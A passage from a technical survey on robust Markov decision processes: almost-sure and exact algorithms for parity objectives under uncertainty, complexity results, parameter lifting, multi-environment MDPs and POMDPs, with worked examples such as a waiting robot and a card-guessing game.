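Suppose the policy always picks *a*. At each visit to *hub*, nature chooses the probability that the run moves on to *gate*. Let $L$ be the probability that the run ever moves on. A run that stays at *hub* forever succeeds, and a run that moves on fails with probability 1/3, so the probability of success is $1-L/3$. Nature minimises this by making $L=1$, which gives a success probability of 2/3.

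The almost-sure winning region contains only *win*. Nature keeps a run that uses a away from *win* by holding it at *hub* forever. The run then succeeds without reaching the region. A policy that is guaranteed to leave *hub* has to pick b at some point, and then it reaches *win* with probability 1/3. A planner that maximised the probability of reaching the region would therefore choose b and halve the guarantee.

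The worst-case equation does not settle the matter either. For *hub* it reads

$$V=\max\{1/3,\ \min\{V,\,2/3\}\},$$

and every number from 1/3 to 2/3 solves it. Value iteration from below stops at 1/3. The largest solution is the right one here, but if *hub* were not an accepting state, a run that stayed there would fail and the smallest would be right. Only the acceptance condition decides between them.

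Both difficulties disappear if the lower bound for *gate* is 0.01 instead of 0. The run then leaves *hub* with probability 1, and a policy that always picks *a* reaches *win* with probability 2/3. Bahmani and colleagues mention a known construction that converts any stochastic parity game into a reachability game, but it adds transitions with extremely small probabilities, which make iterative methods slow.

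### Two tests for the almost-sure question

The almost-sure question is easier than computing the exact probability. The 2025 paper by Asadi and colleagues answers it without listing corners or assuming anything about the structure of the model. Its algorithms obtain all their information about the uncertainty sets from two yes-or-no tests, which the paper calls oracles. Each test takes a state $s$ and a set of states $B$:

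- The policy's test succeeds if some action gives $B$ a positive probability under every admissible distribution.
- Nature's test succeeds if, for every action, some admissible distribution gives $B$ a positive probability.

For intervals, the first test takes a few additions. Nature can keep the next state out of $B$ exactly when every lower bound inside $B$ is 0 and the upper bounds outside $B$ sum to at least 1. For an $L_1$ set with error margin $d$, nature has to move all of $B$'s estimated probability $c$ to states outside $B$. This changes the distribution by a total of $2c$, so nature can do it if $2c\le d$. For any set defined by linear inequalities, a planner can run both tests by checking whether a system of inequalities has a solution.

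An error margin around an estimated distribution can also add transitions, because it may let nature give a small probability to a state that the action should not reach. If the uncertainty set allows this for all states, nature's test always succeeds. Many papers therefore restrict nature to next states with positive probability in the estimate.

Applying the tests repeatedly gives the states from which one side can force a visit to a target set $T$ with positive probability. The policy's positive attractor to $T$ is computed by starting with $T$ and adding every state where the policy's test succeeds for the current set, until nothing changes. From a state added in round $i$, the policy can reach $T$ within $i$ steps with positive probability, whatever nature does. Nature's positive attractor is computed the same way, using nature's test.

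These probabilities have a common positive minimum because Asadi and colleagues assume that the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded.

### Removing states until the target is certain

To find the states from which a policy can reach $T$ almost surely, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute the policy's attractor to $T$, and let $B$ be the states outside it. From $B$, nature can keep the run away from $T$ forever.
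2. Compute nature's attractor to $B$, and call it $Z$. From $Z$, nature can bring the run into $B$ with positive probability, so no policy reaches $T$ almost surely.
3. Delete $Z$, together with every action that could lead into it.

The loop ends when $B$ is empty. From every remaining state, the policy then has at least a fixed positive probability of reaching $T$ within a fixed number of steps. If it does not reach $T$ in those steps, it is still in a remaining state and the same bound applies again, so it reaches $T$ with probability 1.

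Asadi and colleagues illustrate the loop with a five-state example whose target is $s_5$. In $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, action a leads either to the next state in the chain or to $s_5$. The two probabilities may differ from (0.5, 0.5) by at most 0.2 in Euclidean distance, so each lies between about 0.36 and 0.64. Action b leaves the state unchanged. It is available everywhere except in $s_3$, and is the only action in $s_4$ and $s_5$.

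| Round | $B$ | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_4$ | $s_3$, $s_4$ | $s_4$ has no way out, and the only action in $s_3$ may lead to $s_4$ |
| 2 | $s_2$ | $s_2$ | action a might lead to $s_3$, so only waiting is left |
| 3 | $s_1$ | $s_1$ | action a might lead to $s_2$, so only waiting is left |

Only $s_5$ remains. The loop needs more than one round because each deletion removes an action that an earlier state relied on, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the length of the chain. The deleted states can still have good guarantees. From $s_1$, a policy that keeps choosing $a$ misses $s_5$ only if it fails three times in a row, so its guaranteed probability of reaching $s_5$ is $1-0.64^3\approx 0.74$.

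Nature cannot remove any transition in this example. If the allowed distance were 0.8 instead of 0.2, nature could give $s_5$ the probability 0 at every step. The policy's test would then fail in $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the loop would delete all four states in the first round, and the guaranteed probability from $s_1$ would drop from 0.74 to 0.

With $n$ states, computing an attractor takes at most about $n^2$ tests, and the loop runs at most $n$ times, so the algorithm needs on the order of $n^3$ tests.

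### From reachability to parity

For a parity condition, Asadi and colleagues adapt Zielonka's algorithm, a classical method for parity games without chance. Suppose the highest number $d$ is even, so visiting it infinitely often satisfies the condition. The algorithm computes the policy's attractor to the states numbered $d$. In the rest of the model, nature can avoid $d$, so the algorithm calls itself there with the roles swapped and only the numbers below $d$. The recursive call returns the states from which nature can make the highest recurring number odd with probability 1. The algorithm deletes nature's attractor to those states and starts again, until the recursive call returns no states.

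A suitable policy then satisfies the parity condition almost surely from every remaining state. If the run enters the attractor infinitely often, it almost surely visits $d$ infinitely often. Otherwise it eventually stays in the rest of the model. Nature cannot win with probability 1 from any state there, so the policy can guarantee a success probability of at least some $m > 0$ from each of those states.

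A zero–one law strengthens the lower bound $m$ on the probability of success to 1. As a run goes on, the probability of success given its history so far tends to 1 on runs that succeed and to 0 on runs that fail. Since this probability never falls below $m$, it cannot tend to 0, so the runs that fail have total probability 0.

In the five-state example, suppose $s_2$ and $s_4$ have the number 1 and the other states have the number 2. The first round deletes $s_3$ and $s_4$, and the second deletes $s_2$, as before. This time $s_1$ is kept because the policy can stay there forever, where the number is always 2.

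The recursion needs on the order of $n^{d+2}$ tests. This is polynomial for any fixed $d$, which covers Büchi conditions, safety and reachability. A second version needs $n^{O(\log d)}$ tests, a quasi-polynomial bound. The sets deleted in different rounds do not overlap, so at most one can contain more than half the states. The second version therefore looks for small sets first and runs the longer search for a large set only once.

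### Tests of the almost-sure algorithms

Asadi and colleagues compared the reachability algorithm with an existing policy-iteration method for long-run average reward in robust MDPs. To answer the almost-sure question with that method, they rewarded only the steps spent at the target and checked whether the best guaranteed average was 1. Half of the test models were versions of Frozen Lake, a grid world of 100 to 6,400 cells with slippery ice and holes. The rest came from a public collection of verification benchmarks. Each run had a 60-second limit on a laptop.

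| Uncertainty sets | Instances | New algorithm | Average-reward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ | 432 | 426 | 81 |
| $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ only | 288 | 283 | 81 |

The second row is the fairer comparison. The average-reward method works on the game of corners, so it cannot handle $L_2$ sets, which are round and generally have infinitely many extreme points. The new algorithm also does less, because it only checks whether the value is 1, while the older method computes the value. On the instances that both solved, the new algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and the older one took more than 6.

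More uncertainty sometimes made synthesis faster. On Frozen Lake with $L_2$ sets, the average time fell from 10.3 seconds to 0.3 as the largest allowed distance rose from 0.5 to 1.5. Two distributions can be at most about 1.41 apart in $L_2$ distance, so at the upper end nature can choose almost any distribution. The algorithm then probably deletes most states in the first round.

The parity task was to alternate forever between resources on the left and right edges of the grid. The simple recursion solved all 135 instances and the quasi-polynomial version solved 120, so the better worst-case bound did not help on these models.

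### Exact values for a fixed policy

In August 2026, Asadi and colleagues published an algorithm that computes the exact best guaranteed probability of satisfying any parity condition. It handles uncertainty sets that linear inequalities can describe, using extra variables if necessary. An $L_1$ set over $n$ next states can need exponentially many inequalities without extra variables, but only $2n+1$ with one extra variable per next state for the size of its error. The algorithm does not cover likelihood sets or $L_2$ sets.

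The algorithm alternates between evaluating and improving a memoryless policy. Once the policy is fixed, only nature still has choices, so the model is in effect an ordinary MDP in which nature picks the actions. De Alfaro's theorem on end components applies again, but an end component is now a set of states within which nature can keep the run while still moving between any two of them.

The algorithm first finds the set $W$ of all states in end components whose highest number is odd. To do this, it computes the maximal end components and adds those with an odd highest number to $W$. If the highest number is even, it removes the states with that number and searches the rest of the component. From any state in $W$, nature can make the specification fail with probability 1. Since every run ends up in some end component, nature does best by maximising the probability of reaching $W$. The policy's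 guaranteed probability of satisfying the specification is therefore the probability of never reaching $W$ under that choice, which reduces the parity problem to a safety problem.

This step matters for the waiting robot with the interval [0, 0.2], where strategy improvement on nature's choices could stop at the wrong value of 1. The waiting state has an odd number and nature can keep the run there, so the state belongs to $W$ and gets the correct value of 0.

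A linear program then computes the safety probability. It treats probability as a fluid: one unit enters at the starting state $s_0$ and flows along the transitions until it reaches a state whose value is already known to be 0 or 1. Let $x_s$ be the expected number of visits to $s$, and $f_{s,s'}$ the expected number of moves from $s$ to $s'$. For every state $s$ whose value is not yet known, and with intervals as the uncertainty sets, the constraints are

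$$x_s=[s=s_0]+\sum_{s'}f_{s',s},\qquad \sum_{s'}f_{s,s'}=x_s,\qquad \underline{P}(s,s')\,x_s\le f_{s,s'}\le \overline{P}(s,s')\,x_s,$$

where $[s=s_0]$ is 1 at the starting state and 0 elsewhere, and the first sum covers only states with unknown values. All variables are nonnegative. Nature minimises the total flow into the states with value 1.

Nature controls the probabilities and, through them, the number of visits, so a direct formulation would multiply two unknowns. The program avoids this by using the product, $f_{s,s'}=x_s\,p(s')$, as the variable. Dividing the flow out of $s$ by $x_s$ recovers the distribution that nature chose.

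For the policy that always picks a at *hub*, the set $W$ contains only *lose*. If $y$ is the flow from *hub* back to itself, then *hub* has $1+y$ visits, and the flow on to *gate* is $(1+y)-y=1$. The flow from *gate* into *win* is therefore 2/3 for any $y$, so nature can delay the run at *hub* without lowering the probability of success. Solving one such program for each starting state gives all the values in polynomial time.

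### Improving the policy in two ways

Once the algorithm has a policy's values, it searches for states where some action has a higher worst-case one-step value than the state's current value. It switches the policy to the best action in every such state. Asadi and colleagues call this a quantitative improvement.

In the four-state model, this is not always enough. Suppose the policy starts with b, so *hub* has the value 1/3. The one-step value of a is the smaller of 1/3, if nature stays at *hub*, and 2/3, if it moves to *gate*. Since that minimum is also 1/3, the algorithm keeps b, although a guarantees 2/3.

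The algorithm finds the better action through a qualitative improvement. It groups states by their current value $r$ and treats each group with $r<1$ as a separate small model. In this model, the policy may use only actions whose worst-case one-step value is $r$, nature may use only distributions that attain this worst case, and leaving the group counts as failure. The algorithm then runs the almost-sure procedure from the 2025 paper on the small model. If the policy can win there with probability 1 from some states, the algorithm switches the policy to the winning actions in those states.

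In the group with value 1/3, which contains only *hub*, both actions qualify. Action b fails because it leaves the group. For a, the only distribution that attains 1/3 keeps the run at *hub*, where it visits an accepting state forever, so the policy switches to a. Nature can now keep the run at *hub* and lose, or let it move to *gate*, which is worth 2/3. Either way, the value of *hub* rises above 1/3. Nature has the same kind of choice after every such switch, so the value always rises in the states where the policy switches.

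In the next round, *hub* and *gate* both have value 2/3. Nature can move from *hub* to *gate* without changing the value, and from *gate* the run leaves the group, so the policy cannot win there with probability 1. Action b has value only 1/3. Neither kind of improvement is available, so the algorithm stops with the correct value.

For reachability, quantitative improvements are enough. In general, each round produces a strictly better policy, so the algorithm never examines the same policy twice. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of memoryless deterministic policies, which is $k^n$ for $n$ states and $k$ actions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 states and three actions. In their experiments, Asadi and colleagues observed far fewer rounds than this bound allows. The algorithm needs only a polynomial amount of memory, whereas the game of corners may be too large to write down.

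### How hard the threshold question is

Asadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether some policy guarantees at least a given probability $\lambda$ is in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

An optimal memoryless policy proves a "yes" answer, and the polynomial-time evaluation confirms that it guarantees at least $\lambda$. Nature's optimal choice of one corner for each state and action proves a "no" answer. Fixing those distributions leaves an ordinary MDP, and known methods confirm in polynomial time that no policy reaches $\lambda$ in it. There may be exponentially many corners, but the proof lists only one per state and action, and each can be written with a moderate number of digits.

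Both arguments depend on memoryless optimality. A strategy that used the whole history might have no short description.

The problem is in NP ∩ coNP, so it is very unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP and coNP would be equal if it were. A polynomial-time algorithm would still be a surprise, because it would also solve stochastic parity games, which are all special cases of robust MDPs. In these games, the uncertainty set contains all distributions over the available next states where the opponent moves, and a single distribution where the policy or chance moves. In August 2026, Asadi and colleagues described finding a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic parity games as a long-standing open problem. The best bound they cite is for a randomised algorithm that is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial.

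### Many next states or few

The experiments in the 2026 paper compare the new algorithm with policy iteration on the explicit game of corners. Both programs had 120 seconds per instance on an ordinary computer, and their values agreed on every benchmark that both solved. How the two compared depended on how many next states each action has.

| Benchmark | Next states per action | Faster method |
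|---|---|---|
| Garnet (random models) | about $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ states | new algorithm |
| Inventory management | about $\sqrt{n}$ | new algorithm |
| Frozen Lake | at most 3 | explicit game |

On the first two benchmarks, the explicit game ran out of time at a few hundred states. The new algorithm solved instances about ten times as large, up to roughly 1,200 states for inventory management. At the largest sizes both could handle, it was 10 to 100 times as fast. Both methods took somewhat longer on parity conditions than on reachability.

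On Frozen Lake, which Asadi and colleagues tested only for reachability, each uncertainty set has only a few corners. The explicit game was about ten times as fast as their method on grids of the same size, and it solved grids with more than 10,000 cells. They attribute the difference to the general linear-programming solver that their method uses for nature's inner problem. For intervals and $L_1$ sets, sorting the next states would solve that problem with much less work, so a specialised implementation might narrow the gap. It would still need linear programs to evaluate each policy.

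Building the game is reasonable when each action has at most three or four next states. Models of continuous systems often have hundreds, which is too many. If the uncertainty is graph-preserving, the simpler methods of the previous section are preferable. Raising a lower bound from 0 to a tiny positive number makes those methods applicable, but it can also change the guarantee completely, as it does for the waiting robot.

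### Why the complexity results differ

Bahmani and colleagues give much higher complexity bounds than Asadi and colleagues for what looks like the same problem. They prove that the almost-sure question for interval MDPs is complete for exponential time when the specification is a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, and for doubly exponential time when it is an LTL formula. The bounds differ because the two groups count different things as the input.

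| Input | Almost-sure question | Threshold question |
|---|---|---|
| Product model with a parity condition | quasi-polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Interval MDP and nondeterministic Büchi automaton | EXPTIME-complete | UEXPTIME ∩ coUEXPTIME |
| Interval MDP and LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete | up to one exponential more than for an automaton |

UEXPTIME ∩ coUEXPTIME is an exponential-time counterpart of NP ∩ coNP, with the extra condition that each correct answer has exactly one proof.

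Asadi and colleagues start from the finished product model and measure complexity in terms of its size, while Bahmani and colleagues count the work of building it. Their results are consistent because the product can be exponentially larger than the original automaton, so an algorithm that is quasi-polynomial in the size of the product can be exponential in the size of the automaton.

The exponential and doubly exponential lower bounds on running time already hold for ordinary MDPs with known probabilities, so this part of the complexity comes from the specification, not the uncertainty. Once the specification is fixed, allowing transition probabilities a lower bound of zero does affect the complexity. With graph-preserving intervals, planners can use a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton and answer the almost-sure question in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the automaton. Without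 graph preservation, planners need a deterministic or good-for-games parity automaton, which may be much larger, and the best known bound for the resulting parity condition is quasi-polynomial.

Bahmani and colleagues derive their exponential-time bound from the game of corners, whose size can be exponential in the sizes of both the interval MDP and the automaton. The tests and linear programs of Asadi and colleagues avoid the exponential dependence on the size of the interval MDP. For a short, fixed specification such as the delivery task, whose automaton has four states, the almost-sure question can therefore be answered in time polynomial in the size of the building's model, even when nature can remove transitions.

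## When the unknown probabilities are fixed or the state is hidden

The methods so far allow transition probabilities to change at every step. In many systems, though, the unknown probability is fixed, like the bias of a coin. Suppose a system moves from state *s* to *h* with probability $p$ and otherwise to *t*, then returns to *s*. Its engineers know only that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The specification X h ∧ XXX t requires *h* on the first trial and *t* on the second.

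Under static uncertainty, the same $p$ applies to both trials, so the probability of success is $p(1-p)$. Its lowest value is 0.24, at either end of the interval. Under dynamic uncertainty, $p$ can be 0.4 in the first trial and 0.6 in the second, which lowers the probability of success to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

### Why the difference matters for LTL but not for reachability

Nature can imitate a fixed choice by repeating it, so the dynamic worst case is never higher than the static one. For plain reachability under rectangular uncertainty the two are equal, because nature has an optimal strategy that picks the same distribution at every visit to a given state and action. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) proves this for the lowest and highest reachability probabilities in interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs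 with one action per state. Suilen and colleagues credit Iyengar with the corresponding result for rewards. A policy that learns from experience cannot improve the guarantee, because nature has a fixed choice against which no policy can exceed the worst-case value, even if the policy knows that choice.

With an LTL formula, nature's optimal strategy is memoryless on the product model, so its choice can depend on the automaton's state. In the example, *s* appears twice in the product, once before the first trial and once before the second. Nature picks 0.4 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, which a fixed $p$ does not allow. If the acceptance condition depends only on the MDP's own states, as with GF kitchen, knowing the automaton's state does not help nature, and the two readings agree again.

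Standard robust dynamic programming on the product therefore gives a guarantee that is still valid when the unknown probability is fixed, but may be too low. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, warn that the resulting bounds are overly conservative. The guarantee can be 0 even when the specification holds with probability 1. For example, let $p$ lie anywhere in [0, 1], and let the specification require two consecutive trials with the same result at some point. Any fixed $p$ satisfies it with probability 1. If nature can choose $p$ anew before each trial, it can force the opposite of the previous result every time, so the product gives a guarantee of 0. With the interval [0.01, 0.99], each trial repeats the previous result with probability at least 0.01, so the guarantee is 1 whether $p$ is fixed or varies.

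PCTL formulas can distinguish the readings even without an automaton. Sen and colleagues point out that this takes at least two probability operators, which need not be nested. For example, $\mathcal{P}_{\ge 0.5}(\mathrm{X}\,h)\vee\mathcal{P}_{\ge 0.5}(\mathrm{X}\,t)$ holds in *s* for every fixed $p$, since either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least 0.5. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can choose a different $p$ for each operator, so both disjuncts fail and the formula is false.

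### The complexity of a fixed unknown

When the same fixed $p$ applies at several steps, the probability of success is a polynomial in $p$, and the minimum of this polynomial may not lie at an end of the interval. For example, if the specification requires the first two results to be equal, the probability of success is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$. Checking only the corners of the uncertainty set would miss this minimum, although it is enough for a dynamic nature.

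Sen and colleagues treat the unknown probabilities as variables and check whether a system of polynomial constraints has a real solution. This can be decided using polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger, 2008) extends the analysis to ω-PCTL, a version of PCTL that can also express conditions such as "infinitely often". *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains* (Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell, 2013) studies the best or worst fixed probabilities for LTL.

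| Specification of an interval Markov chain | Fixed probabilities | Probabilities chosen again at every visit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P-complete | same values |
| PCTL | in PSPACE; NP-hard and coNP-hard | PSPACE in 2006, coNP in 2008, later polynomial time |
| ω-PCTL | in PSPACE; NP-hard and coNP-hard | in coNP |
| LTL | in EXPSPACE; PSPACE-hard | in 2EXPTIME |

Given Puggelli and colleagues' polynomial-time result for PCTL, fixed probabilities make the PCTL problem harder, unless P equals NP. For LTL, fixed probabilities lower the best upper bound from doubly exponential time to exponential space, since any problem solvable in exponential space can also be solved in doubly exponential time. With fixed probabilities, no player makes choices during the run, so Benedikt and colleagues can use unambiguous automata instead of deterministic ones. Unambiguous automata have at most one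 accepting run per trace and are only exponentially larger than the formula. If the number of unknown probabilities is also constant, the LTL problem is PSPACE-complete.

The remaining difficulty comes from the polynomials. Benedikt and colleagues show that a specification can encode any of them. They build a chain with one biased coin per variable and a specification that accepts exactly the toss sequences that correspond to the polynomial's terms. The probability of satisfying the specification then equals the polynomial up to a constant factor. Finding the best fixed probabilities is therefore as hard as deciding whether a polynomial can reach a given threshold when its variables lie between 0 and 1.

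In practice, Benedikt and colleagues improve the probabilities step by step, giving more weight to transitions that successful runs use often. This procedure converges, but possibly to a local optimum, which is a serious limitation for worst-case analysis. A local minimum shows that the probability of success can be that low, but a different fixed choice of transition probabilities might make it lower, so the minimum is not a guaranteed lower bound.

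### Unknowns that several transitions share

In a parametric MDP, the formulas for several transition probabilities can share a parameter. The delivery robot's engineers could write $x$ for the slide probability on both the outward and return crossings of the wet floor. The product of a model with static uncertainty is also parametric, because the two copies of *s* share $p$. Benedikt and colleagues note that this sharing prevents the usual reduction to reachability.

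Shared parameters make the uncertainty non-rectangular, so the best policy may need to randomise. Suppose the robot has one chance to call a lift. The left lift works with probability $x$ and the right one with probability $1-x$, where $x$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Choosing either lift outright guarantees a success probability of only 0.2. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose, the probability is $0.5x+0.5(1-x)=0.5$ whatever $x$ is. A rectangular model would still give a guarantee of 0.2 for the coin toss, because it allows $x$ to take a different value for each lift.

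Suilen and colleagues summarise the known results for discounted rewards with static uncertainty and convex uncertainty sets:

| Dependencies between nature's choices | Policies that suffice | Evaluating a given policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | memoryless, deterministic | polynomial time |
| Only between actions in the same state | memoryless, randomised | polynomial time |
| Between different states | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

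The lifts belong in the middle row, where the results assume that nature does not see the latest action, and the wet floor belongs in the last row.

Much of the work on parametric MDPs addresses parameter synthesis rather than robust synthesis. Suilen and colleagues explain that parameter synthesis usually means deciding whether some parameter value exists for which every policy meets the specification. This suits a designer who can still choose, say, the reliability of a component. Robust synthesis means finding one policy that meets the specification for every parameter value. Even with memoryless deterministic policies, parameter synthesis is NP-complete for a fixed number of parameters and, for an arbitrary number, as hard as solving general systems of polynomial constraints.

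### Parameter lifting

Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) introduced a faster approximate method, parameter lifting, in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*. It bounds the probability of reaching a target over a whole region of parameter values in two steps:

1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter, so that the copies may take different values.
2. At each state, let nature pick the lowest or the highest value of each copy.

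A parametric Markov chain becomes an ordinary MDP in which nature picks the actions, and a parametric MDP becomes a stochastic game. The two extreme values of each parameter copy are enough because, when all other copies are fixed, the probability of reaching the target has the form $f/(1-g)$, where $f$ and $g$ are linear in that copy, and such a ratio is monotonic over the interval. The argument requires that no parameter occur with a power above one, and Quatmann and colleagues also assume graph-preserving uncertainty.

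The first step again lets nature choose a different $p$ for each trial, as a dynamic nature can, so the bound for X h ∧ XXX t is again 0.16. But the planner can now split the interval for $p$ and bound each piece separately. On [0.4, 0.5], for instance, the worst combination is $p=0.4$ for the first trial and $p=0.5$ for the second, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The lowest of these bounds holds for the whole interval.

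| Equal pieces of [0.4, 0.6] | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.23 |

Further cuts bring the guarantee as close to the true 0.24 as the engineers like.

Cutting the region into pieces can mislead when the planner must also choose a policy, because different policies may be best on different pieces. Suppose the planner in the two-lift example cuts the range of $x$ at 0.5. The right lift guarantees a success probability of 0.5 on the lower half, and the left lift guarantees the same on the upper half. So for every $x$ some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.5, but neither policy guarantees more than 0.2 over the full range. To certify a single policy, the planner has to fix it first and cut the region only to evaluate it.

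Quatmann and colleagues measured how long it takes to classify at least 95% of the parameter space as meeting or violating a specification. For a parametric MDP with 1.3 million states and two parameters, it took 27 minutes. PRISM's method, which relies on an unsound heuristic, timed out after an hour on almost all benchmarks. The number of parameters matters more than the number of states. A vehicle model with 379 states needed 162 regions and less than a second with two parameters, but 621,175 regions and about 16 minutes with four.

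Later work relaxes the conditions. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) uses finer abstractions and also allows integer parameters. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) applies lifting to continuous-time systems with a deadline. It adds auxiliary parameters where the extreme values might otherwise not lie at the corners of the region.

### Guarantees from sampled parameter values

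A policy that must work for every parameter value may have to be very cautious. Schnitzer and colleagues instead assume that the parameters vary from one deployment to the next according to an unknown distribution, as wind conditions do for a drone. They train a policy on some sampled environments, evaluate it on others, and then bound the risk that its probability of success in a new environment falls below a stated level.

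Suppose the engineers knew the policy's exact probability of success in each of $N$ sampled test environments and stated the lowest. If the policy's probability of success were below this value in more than a fraction ε of all environments, all $N$ samples would have had to miss that fraction, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $N=300$ and ε = 0.015, this bound is about 0.01, so the engineers could be about 99% confident that the risk of a new environment falling below the stated value is at most 0.015.

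Schnitzer and colleagues do not know the test environments exactly either, so they observe runs in each one, build an interval MDP that contains the true model with high confidence, and compute a lower bound on the policy's success. A few of the 300 lower bounds may be wrong. Requiring all of them to be right would lower the overall confidence too much, so they allow for a small number of errors in the proof and accept a slightly higher risk.

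On a drone benchmark with 4,096 states, the method guaranteed a success probability of 0.710 with a risk of at most 0.027. The policy's true success probability in the worst test environment was 0.711, and the measured risk was 0.003. Engineers can guarantee a higher success probability by discarding the worst test environments, but this raises the bound on the risk to 0.052 if they discard five and 0.075 if they discard ten.

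This is weaker than a guaranteed probability, because it allows the policy to do badly in a small share of environments and doesn't limit how badly. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) keeps the worst-case view and addresses a single system with unknown parameters. It infers from samples which parameter values are plausible and synthesises a policy that is robust against all of them.

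### Learning which environment is the true one

If the possible transition probabilities can be listed, the problem can be modelled as a multi-environment MDP, which is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of these environments applies from the start and never changes. Only the state is observable, so the policy cannot depend directly on which environment applies. A policy's guaranteed probability of success is its probability of success in the worst environment.

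*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates the model with a deck of three cards. In one environment, the deck holds two copies of card 1 and one of card 2. In the other, it holds one copy of card 1 and two of card 2. The player can either draw a card, which then goes back into the deck, or guess which card is duplicated. The player wins only by guessing correctly.

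A player who has to guess at once can guarantee a 0.5 probability of winning by tossing a coin, while any deterministic guess is certain to lose in one of the environments. If the player may draw first and then guesses the card that came up more often, the probability of winning in either environment is 0.67 after one draw, 0.79 after five and 0.94 after 21. A rectangular model of this game would give a guarantee of 0, because nature could choose the duplicate card after the guess.

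No number of draws makes the win certain, since the rarer card can always come up more often by chance. The supremum of the winning probability over all policies is 1, but no policy attains it. On rectangular robust MDPs with ω-regular specifications, some policy always attains the supremum. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, contrast this card game with one that uses a 52-card deck with one card missing. The player can draw until the other 51 cards have all appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, and then name the missing one, which wins with probability 1.

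The two decks correspond to two ways of learning. Seeing a card proves that it is not the missing one, so the set of possible environments shrinks for good. With a duplicate card, every draw is possible in both environments and changes only how likely each one is. Bordais and Raskin track this with Bayes' rule. If the player starts with a belief of 3/4 that card 2 is the duplicate, drawing card 2 raises it to

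$$\frac{\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23}=\frac67,$$

and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5.

Policies may need a lot of memory to learn in this way. Raskin and Sankur introduced the model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They give a reachability problem with two environments where at least one of the best possible pairs of probabilities can be achieved only with infinite memory.

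Deciding whether some policy reaches a goal almost surely in every environment is PSPACE-complete. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) proved that the same holds for parity and Rabin conditions. With $k$ environments, the set of environments that are still possible can take up to $2^k-1$ values. But it can shrink at most $k-1$ times along any single run, so an algorithm can explore the cases one at a time without storing them all.

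Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues prove that deciding whether the supremum is 1 for a parity condition is also PSPACE-complete. If the number of environments is fixed, both questions can be decided in polynomial time. Deterministic policies suffice in both cases, but guarantees below 1 can require randomisation, as the immediate guess shows.

Approximating the best guarantee itself is harder, and is NP-hard even with just two environments and no cycles. The algorithm that Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues published in 2025 needs doubly exponential memory. Bordais and Raskin reduced this to polynomial memory if the probabilities in the input are written in unary, and to exponential memory otherwise.

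They first solve an easier problem, in which chance draws the environment from a known prior distribution and the policy maximises its average probability of success. Their algorithm updates its belief about the environment during the run and drops any environment whose probability gets close to 0. Dropping an environment with belief $b$ changes the value by at most $b$, so the error stays small.

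They then prove that the best worst-case guarantee equals the best average value under the worst prior. For the immediate guess, a player who assigns probability $b$ to the first environment can win with probability $\max(b,1-b)$. The worst prior is $b=0.5$, which gives 0.5, the same value the coin toss guarantees.

### Policies that cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy receives an observation instead of the state, and several states can produce the same observation. A robot with a poor camera may know that it is in a corridor but not which one. A multi-environment MDP also hides something from the policy, but only the environment, which never changes. This makes a large difference to what algorithms can decide:

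| Question | Multi-environment MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy reach the goal almost surely? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can a policy satisfy a parity condition almost surely? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Is the supremum for reaching the goal equal to 1? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| What is the best probability, to within ε? | polynomial or exponential memory | undecidable |

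"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for all models, however long it runs.

Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment MDPs as a subclass of POMDPs, since a POMDP can treat the environment as a hidden part of the state. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues disagree, because an opponent picks the environment in a multi-environment MDP and a POMDP has no opponent. They add that deterministic policies suffice in POMDPs but not in multi-environment MDPs. Suilen and colleagues' description is right when the environment has a known prior, since it is then a random hidden state, but the objection holds for the worst case.

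A robust POMDP combines hidden states with uncertainty sets. Ordinary POMDPs are a special case, so every question that is undecidable for them is also undecidable for robust POMDPs. With hidden states, whether the uncertainty is static or dynamic matters even for plain reachability with rectangular uncertainty. For example, suppose a machine drops a parcel into the left or the right of two closed bins, with an unknown probability anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot opens one bin. If that bin is empty, the machine takes the parcel back and drops it again.

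A robot that opens the left and right bins in turn finds the parcel with probability 1 if the drop probability is fixed. If nature can choose the probability again each time, it can always put the parcel in the bin that the robot will not open, and the robot never succeeds. In a fully observed model, the robot would not need memory to reach a goal, so nature could not exploit that memory. In this example, a robot that picks a bin at random succeeds with probability 1 in both cases. Suilen and colleagues report that in other robust POMDPs, even the optimal values differ between the two cases.

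### Finite-memory policies

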